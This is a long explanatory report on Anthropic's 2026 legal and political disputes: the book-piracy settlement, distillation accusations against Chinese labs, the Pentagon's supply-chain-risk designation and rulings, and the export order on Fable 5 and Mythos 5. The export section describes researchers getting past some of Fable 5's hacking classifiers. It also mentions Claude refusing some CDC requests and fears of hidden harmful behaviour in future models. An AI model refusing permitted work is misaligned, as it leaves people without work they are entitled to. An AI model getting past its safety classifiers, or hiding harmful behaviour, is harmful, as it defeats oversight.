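Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books. Judge William Alsup, who first handled the case, held that AI companies may train on legally bought books but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). He thought the authors had "a strong case on the downloading", though not a certain one. The two sides settled before trial, so the deal sets no precedent for other AI companies.

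The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each. That is four times the usual legal minimum of $750, but far below the maximum of $150,000 for deliberate infringement, which would have totalled $72 billion. The settlement includes only books on an agreed list that their owners had registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Owners gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying and use of the books for training, but kept any claims about what Claude produces and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

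Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported several appeals, mostly from law firms that wanted a share of the fees, and new lawsuits by about 100 authors and publishers who had opted out of the settlement. Anthropic is paying the settlement in instalments until September 2027.

In both cases, the training method is lawful or at least normal, and the alleged wrong is how the company got the material. Alsup accepted training on books but objected to Anthropic pirating them. Kratsios accepted distillation but objected to covert extraction. The Chinese labs allegedly took answers that Anthropic had refused to sell them.

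Some differences between the cases favour Anthropic. The labs allegedly used stolen cards and other people's credentials, which harmed third parties, and built direct competitors to the product they copied. Anthropic also argues that a distilled model gains dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, a problem that copying novels does not create. Other differences favour the labs. Copyright law protects books, while Anthropic's claim to Claude's answers rests largely on its terms of service. Resellers presumably paid for at least some of the access, while Anthropic paid nothing for the pirated books until the authors sued. Anthropic settled that case after both sides had examined the evidence, but no court has tested its accusations against the Chinese labs.

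Anthropic's own piracy therefore weakens any claim it makes to defend creators' rights. But it doesn't affect whether Moonshot opened fake accounts, or whether distillation weakens export controls. Other American AI developers are open to the same criticism, since they also face copyright lawsuits while making the same complaint about China.

### Anthropic's allies against distillation

OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google published findings on distillation attacks. Anthropic said that other companies had seen some of the same operators on their services and that it was sharing technical evidence with other labs.

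OpenAI was slower than the White House to blame Moonshot. On the day of Kratsios's statement, Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT. By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Both Anthropic's biggest rival and the government that had blacklisted Anthropic now shared its position on this issue.

The support strengthened Anthropic's argument more than it protected the company from copying. In June, export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026). In July, Bessent was still only threatening sanctions. The September advisory called for companies to share information but did not specify who would organise the sharing or protect them legally. Agreement about China also did not improve Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon, where Emil Michael attacked the company two days after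 Kratsios's statement.

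## Court rulings and Pentagon orders on military use

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, spent the winter before his July attack on Anthropic negotiating with Amodei over what the military could do with Claude. He then wrote the memo that the Pentagon used to justify calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the lawsuits revealed emails, memos and sworn statements that would normally have stayed private.

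### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), largely from undisputed facts. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. At most, that is $100 million a year, about 0.2% of the run-rate revenue Anthropic announced in May 2026.

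Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the military than for ordinary customers. It let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyze foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the prohibitions.

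In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" by the military and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic's refusal was unusual among the frontier labs selling to the military. OpenAI and xAI agreed to the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

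Anthropic had a different reason for each exception. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, an objection that a better model might remove. It objected to surveillance because it said the law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might legally hold far more data about Americans than its staff could ever read, and a promise to obey the law would not stop it from having an AI system read that data. The Pentagon replied that existing laws and military policies already covered both concerns.

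### From ultimatum to designation

Four separate events often appear as one in accounts of the dispute: the ultimatum, the president's order, Hegseth's order and the formal designation.

- **24 February.** Hegseth met Amodei, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the military, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.
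- **26 February.** Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.
- **27 February, 3:47 p.m.** With more than an hour left before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out.
- **27 February, a little over an hour later.** Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
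- **3 March.** Hegseth made the formal designation. Anthropic received it the next day.

Trump and Hegseth made their announcements on social media and neither cited a law, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out to contractors in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*.

The end of the talks is harder to date. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

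Amodei had written to his staff on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon cut ties. OpenAI was announcing a deal with the Pentagon, and Amodei called the safeguards in it "safety theater". He thought many of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's public statements were "just straight up lies". He told employees that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines. The Information published the message on 4 March. The emails between Amodei and Michael in the court record stop that day, so the leak may have ended any remaining chance of a deal. Hegseth had signed the designation a day earlier, so the leak cannot have caused it, although government lawyers later cited the leaked message in court.

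### The two laws and their reach

Hegseth invoked two laws, with a separate letter for each, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law in a different court, so it could win one case and lose the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
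|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on the security of military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude a supplier from its national security systems | Exclude a supplier from its covered technology purchases more broadly |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
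| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Section 3252 covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command and weapons. It covers a contractor's own tools only when the contract requires them or the work depends significantly on them. A contractor might therefore have to remove Claude from an intelligence system it was building for the Pentagon, but could keep using Claude for its payroll. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the designation under section 4713 also bars contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

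Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" went much further. Read literally, it would have stopped Amazon or Google from selling computing capacity to Anthropic if they wanted to keep their military contracts. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for the ban. But Hegseth did not withdraw it, and Lin noted that the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by passing over contractors who ignored it.

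The clearest instructions to remove Claude came in a 5 March memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer. The memo gave Pentagon departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and extended the ban to all contracts with defence companies. That period ended on 1 September, which probably explains the 31 August deadline that circulated on social media.

Many contractors began looking for ways to end their reliance on Claude before the deadline, according to the Northern District of California. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to the military. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it between half and all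 of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

This is better evidence of lost business than the complaints in the July press coverage, but these customers were reacting to the government. Few seem to have been unhappy with Claude or Anthropic's own behaviour.

It is unclear how much of Claude the Pentagon has removed. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a court-case database entry, reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Removal was apparently still going on in late September, more than three weeks after the 180 days ran out, since Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the Pentagon could "continue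 to remove" Claude.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's most persuasive argument is that elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight. A supplier that can rule out some lawful operations takes part of that decision for itself. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The problem grows as the military comes to depend on a product, which it cannot easily replace during a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

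Michael also gave examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the red lines. If so, a commander might have needed the company's permission during an operation. Michael objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation that the existing contract allowed. In 2025, Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

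The record weakens each example. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operations beyond the two restrictions, and the phone call was part of an offer to relax them. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. The disease agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

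Even taken at face value, these examples are mainly reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another vendor. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. To designate Anthropic, however, the Pentagon needed to show a risk that the company would tamper with its product.

In his memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, and that the Pentagon would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". But Anthropic hands over a finished model, which it cannot then reach, alter or switch off. To change anything, it must supply a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using. By the summer the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic might disable Claude, and argued instead that it might hide something harmful in a future version.

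The government conceded that Claude posed no greater risk of hidden behaviour than any other company's model. Such behaviour is a reasonable concern with any AI model, since tests cannot cover every situation. The government's remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's public statements. Michael had complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and in July he said that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter".

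### The San Francisco rulings

On 26 March Lin blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban and the designation under section 3252 while the case continued. She found that the government's stated reasons were probably a pretext and that the real motive was "unlawful retaliation", according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). Her order did not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude. The Pentagon's technology chief insisted that the ban still stood, and he was right about the designation under section 4713, which was not before her.

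On 27 August she gave her final decision. The government had by then handed over the record of its reasoning, which she called "slim". She ruled for Anthropic on four main grounds:

- **Free speech.** Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its public statements, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements were a substantial motive for it. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without them, and could not.
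- **Fair procedure.** Officials gave Anthropic no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer before punishing it. Lin thought a hearing would have mattered, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude.
- **The meaning of section 3252.** The law is about covert sabotage by an adversary. Openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage.
- **The Pentagon's own rules.** Hegseth never explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered, as the law requires. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

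Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost some claims against agencies such as NASA and the Commerce Department, because they had taken only interim steps or their decisions were not clearly final. Otherwise, Lin decided to void the designation and permanently block both bans. She again left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The timing of the government's actions is the most damaging evidence against it, because it suggests that officials did not expect Anthropic to sabotage its software. Michael wrote his assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports in the court file, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model.

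The same evidence is less conclusive about motive. Hegseth may have been punishing Anthropic for speaking out, as Lin found, or carrying out a threat to get better terms. The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought officials had punished Anthropic in public while seeking a deal in private. The wording of the two posts supports her. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY".

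### The Washington rulings

The D.C. Circuit first considered the other designation, made under section 4713, on 8 April. It refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation's effects until it had ruled, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, Clearinghouse reports. They also thought Anthropic had not shown that the dispute was deterring it from speaking, according to MeriTalk.

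At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice. She called the supply chain risk designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In early June the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

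The judges divided the same way on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that Hegseth had complied with both the 2018 law and the Constitution. He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. On speech, he concluded that Anthropic was designated because it refused the contract terms, not because of its public statements, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

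The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because section 3252 requires an adversary, whereas section 4713 covers manipulation by anyone. A company with good intentions could therefore, in principle, fall under section 4713. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words indicated different threats.

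Lin and the Washington judges cannot easily both be right about free speech, because they gave opposite explanations for the same decision. Hegseth's post offers some support for each explanation, since he complained about both Anthropic's rhetoric and its attempt to limit what the military could do. The Washington judges accepted the Pentagon's account of its fears more readily, while Lin tested that account against what officials had done. Her approach is a more convincing way to establish what happened, but courts often give the military the benefit of the doubt on security, and another court could reasonably do so here.

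### The position in December 2026

One court struck down a designation and another upheld one, as reported in October. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. It cannot rely on section 3252, and the government cannot enforce Trump's ban across other agencies or Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request still appeared undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed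 rulings that favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against Lin's March order had meanwhile been on hold until the Washington decision.

Government lawyers had argued that Anthropic was not suffering, because its revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight, since the growth they cited came after her March order had lifted most of the restrictions. But the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic could evidently withstand being shut out of Pentagon work, while the wider bans might have done serious damage.

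### Who backed Anthropic

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former defence secretary Leon Panetta, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. They also included former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers, who would be unlikely to back a company hostile to the military. Two groups on the right, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, also filed briefs for Anthropic, although Trump's description of the company might suggest that all its supporters were on the left.

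Employees of OpenAI and Google also signed a brief in a personal capacity. OpenAI itself had taken a Pentagon contract on the day Anthropic lost its place there. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of leading AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from openly discussing how AI could go wrong.

The companies mostly acted through trade associations. TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council filed a joint brief (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Microsoft had also backed Anthropic in March, although it is not on the D.C. Circuit's list.

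Such broad support is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was already isolated in the spring, but the industry had its own reasons for offering it. The associations told Lin that the government's actions had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, harming "the entire technology industry, not just Anthropic". Their members feared that the Pentagon could do the same to them. A company could share that fear and still think Anthropic should have accepted the contract, as OpenAI did.

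This support continued after the July dispute over open weights. On 2 October, a week after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, CCIA called the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that it left contractors less certain about what might count as a supply-chain risk.

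## The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department suddenly barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, and they stayed off for nearly three weeks.

### From launch to shutdown

Officials had begun to lose trust in Anthropic before the launch. In April it had given an earlier Mythos model to 12 partners in Project Glasswing and then to about 40 more American software companies, in consultation with US security agencies. The administration later approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly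 cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that could help with hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

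That week Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of that Friday. An official said the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The article also says Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

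At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

### Why a rule about nationality shut out Americans too

Anthropic already refused to serve users in China, but that rule is based on where customers are and who owns them, while Lutnick's order was based on citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a French engineer in Boston from an American at the next desk using the same service through the same office network.

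The R Street Institute, a think tank, explained that people open a cloud service account with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality. They can disguise their location with a virtual private network. Even a perfect check at sign-up would not stop an American from sending the model's answers to a foreign colleague.

Checking users' nationality is even harder when business customers build Claude into their own software, because a request may come from a sales tool or an automated agent with no identifiable person behind it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to find every such connection and work out which foreign staff could reach the models through it. Given more than an evening, Anthropic could perhaps have built a service for verified Americans.

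### A new use of export law

American export controls cover technology as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

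The US government had never before used export controls to control access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The Biden administration had put model weights on the control list, but Trump rescinded that rule. And when a customer sends Fable 5 a question and gets back an answer, the model's weights never leave the servers.

The legal dispute is over whether that exchange "releases" technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it a considerable stretch to say that it does, because the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible, as Anthropic had often warned. But the rules on deemed exports exclude finished software, even though a determined engineer can also take that apart and partly reconstruct it.

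Lutnick also cited an odd regulation for the order. It covers military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to the citizens of every country. Rozenshtein still found the legal basis plausible, more so than that of the Pentagon's designation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground". A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

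In an 18 June letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, four members of the House, two from each party, had asked him what his evidence and criteria were and whether other models had the same capability. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

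### The talks and the return of the models

David Sacks wrote over the weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved" and that the next step was up to Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported that he hoped Fable would soon return to general release. Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say nobody knows how to build for any model.

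On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but kept the restriction on Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time offline at 18 days, counting up to the formal withdrawal.

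Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended work the two sides had been doing for nearly two years. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

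Other labs had reason to pay attention to the export order. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. If a company can lose its product for ignoring the scheme, taking part is not really voluntary.

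### How dangerous was the flaw?

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing it. The officials saw no comparable threat in other companies' models, which they thought fell short of Mythos.

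Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown. It said the technique had found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that no frontier lab could release a new model if held to this standard.

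When the models returned, Anthropic gave more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that the weaker Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. All eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The omitted detail helps explain why officials were alarmed, but their alarm is harder to justify because other models could do the same things.

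Anthropic ran these tests itself. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Anthropic's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Kessler cited the same centre when he told Congress that the government assessed models independently, but he did not say what it had found about Fable 5.

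The two sides also disagreed about what a minor bypass of the safeguards showed. Officials could reasonably worry that if one person got past the safeguards, others would get further and reach Mythos-level hacking skills. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so a minor bypass would let through some of those while the dangerous requests stayed blocked. A "universal" bypass would open up a whole range of attacks, but nobody had found one. The public evidence favored Anthropic's argument, though the company had also conceded that someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually.

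The quarrel over the partner list explains Lutnick's restriction on Mythos 5 much better than a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards does. The flaw does not explain it because Anthropic had selected Mythos 5's users, and they already had the model with fewer safeguards. Lutnick also eased this restriction first, for partners the government had approved.

Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which encouraged the suspicion that the government simply wanted to hurt the company. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Officials were therefore nervous about more than one company, although only Anthropic received a legal order.

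### Amazon's warning

The claim that Amazon warned the government about its own partner is well supported. The Information first reported Jassy's calls, citing two people familiar with them, according to GeekWire. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had spoken to Bessent. A source told Reuters that Jassy was among several technology leaders who had raised concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon researchers had written the report. Amazon did not deny the calls, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it keeps such discussions private.

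Jassy's purpose is much less clear. Herrera and Nolan's sources, who were familiar with Amazon, said that its researchers had told Anthropic about the flaw first, and that Jassy raised it on a call about something else, after which White House officials sent him to Bessent. He also told Bessent that he was worried about every lab's models. Axios reported simply that Amazon called officials to share its findings. Amazon has an obvious interest in making the warning sound incidental.

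Amazon had little to gain from a shutdown. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, planned to put in up to $20 billion more, and sold Claude to its own cloud customers. At least five other companies also called officials, and Kessler insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". The warning probably set off the order, but there is no good evidence that Jassy asked for an order.

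Amazon and Anthropic remained partners. Amazon helped Anthropic review the flaw, then worked with Anthropic, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating how serious such bypasses are. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use.

### Who took Anthropic's side

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director on 14 June. SC Media reported that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders and experts signed it. The signatories asked the government to lift the order because the flaw had exposed only ordinary defensive work, which several other models could do. They considered Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. This defence was awkward for Anthropic, which advertises Mythos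 5 as better at this than any other model.

The signatories know security work and probably wanted the tool back for it. Their letter is good evidence that Anthropic had support among security professionals. Rival labs were quieter. OpenAI declined to comment, and Altman said nothing publicly about the order. In March, by contrast, trade groups representing OpenAI, Google and others had opposed the Pentagon's designation within weeks.

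The silence is hard to interpret because OpenAI stood to win customers from the shutdown but also had its own model awaiting release. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing regime and that companies "will not screw with the White House".

### Allies abroad

Leaders of the G7 met in Évian, France, that week. At a working lunch on 17 June, Altman sat beside Trump, and Amodei sat beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Amodei reportedly urged them to "resist the temptation to splinter" over regulation.

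Macron said it was good that Washington now recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called its reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American AI that could disappear at any moment. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give allied countries or companies access to models such as Mythos, Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly, but argued that Europe should be able to use the best models.

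The export order strained allied governments' relations with the United States, not with Anthropic, from which they wanted more access. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody has done anything wrong" but that countries would be wrong not to diversify, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, thought the ban showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" with the United States over its treatment of foreign users.

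Anthropic could still lose business because of the order. On 16 June France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would use a tool based on models from the French developer Mistral, and cited the shutdown as a reason not to depend on others' goodwill. Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, also reported "huge" interest in Cohere, a Canadian competitor, though the description came from Cohere's own AI chief. The French plan must have been under way before the order, and Bergen and Nussbaum named no foreign customer that had dropped Claude. But a ministry that buys from Mistral to protect itself against Washington has less reason to buy from Anthropic, whatever it thinks of the company.

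The Chinese developer Zhipu also saw an opportunity. The day after the order, it released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 with a post declaring that "science should be global" and that frontier AI should not be a privilege that a few could revoke. The post named neither Anthropic nor the United States, but The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) treats the target as obvious. Training such a model takes longer than a day, so the order can only have changed how Zhipu marketed it. The pitch was a good one because no government order could switch off a downloaded copy.

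GLM-5.2 was not as good as Fable 5, which it was offered to replace. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives Fable 5 an Elo rating of 1,587 on a test of producing business documents, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 1,356 and GLM-5.2 in third with 1,266. By the usual Elo formula, GLM-5.2 would beat Fable 5 about one time in seven. It would beat Opus 4.8, the best Claude model still on sale during the shutdown, more than one time in three.

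## Partners' accounts of competing products and changed terms

Amazon remained Anthropic's partner after the export order, but in the spring and summer of 2026 other companies complained about decisions Anthropic had made without pressure from Washington. They said it had launched a rival design product, secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers, begun keeping copies of their data and started charging heavy users by usage. The Wall Street Journal used several of these complaints in its July article.

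### Claude Design and Figma

Figma makes software that teams use to design websites and apps together. Mike Krieger, a member of its board, had until recently been Anthropic's chief product officer and was now helping to lead Labs, Anthropic's team for experimental products. He resigned from Figma's board on 14 April with immediate effect. According to Figma's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), he had no disagreement with the company over its operations, policies or practices.

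Three days later, on 17 April, Anthropic launched Claude Design, which Krieger's team had built. A user describes a web page, app screen or set of slides, and Claude produces a first version, which the user refines by chatting, commenting on parts of it or moving sliders for spacing and colour. In its launch post, Anthropic also advertised shared editing and a way to pass a finished design straight to Claude Code. Shared editing and the handover from designers to programmers are much of what companies pay Figma for.

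Figma knew that a design tool was coming. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* summarises The Information's June report, *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. Weeks before the launch, Anthropic had asked Figma and Canva, another design company, to act as partners. Just before the release, it added so many features that the product competed directly with theirs, and Figma pulled out. On this account, Figma's grievance was that Anthropic released a different product from the one it had asked Figma to support.

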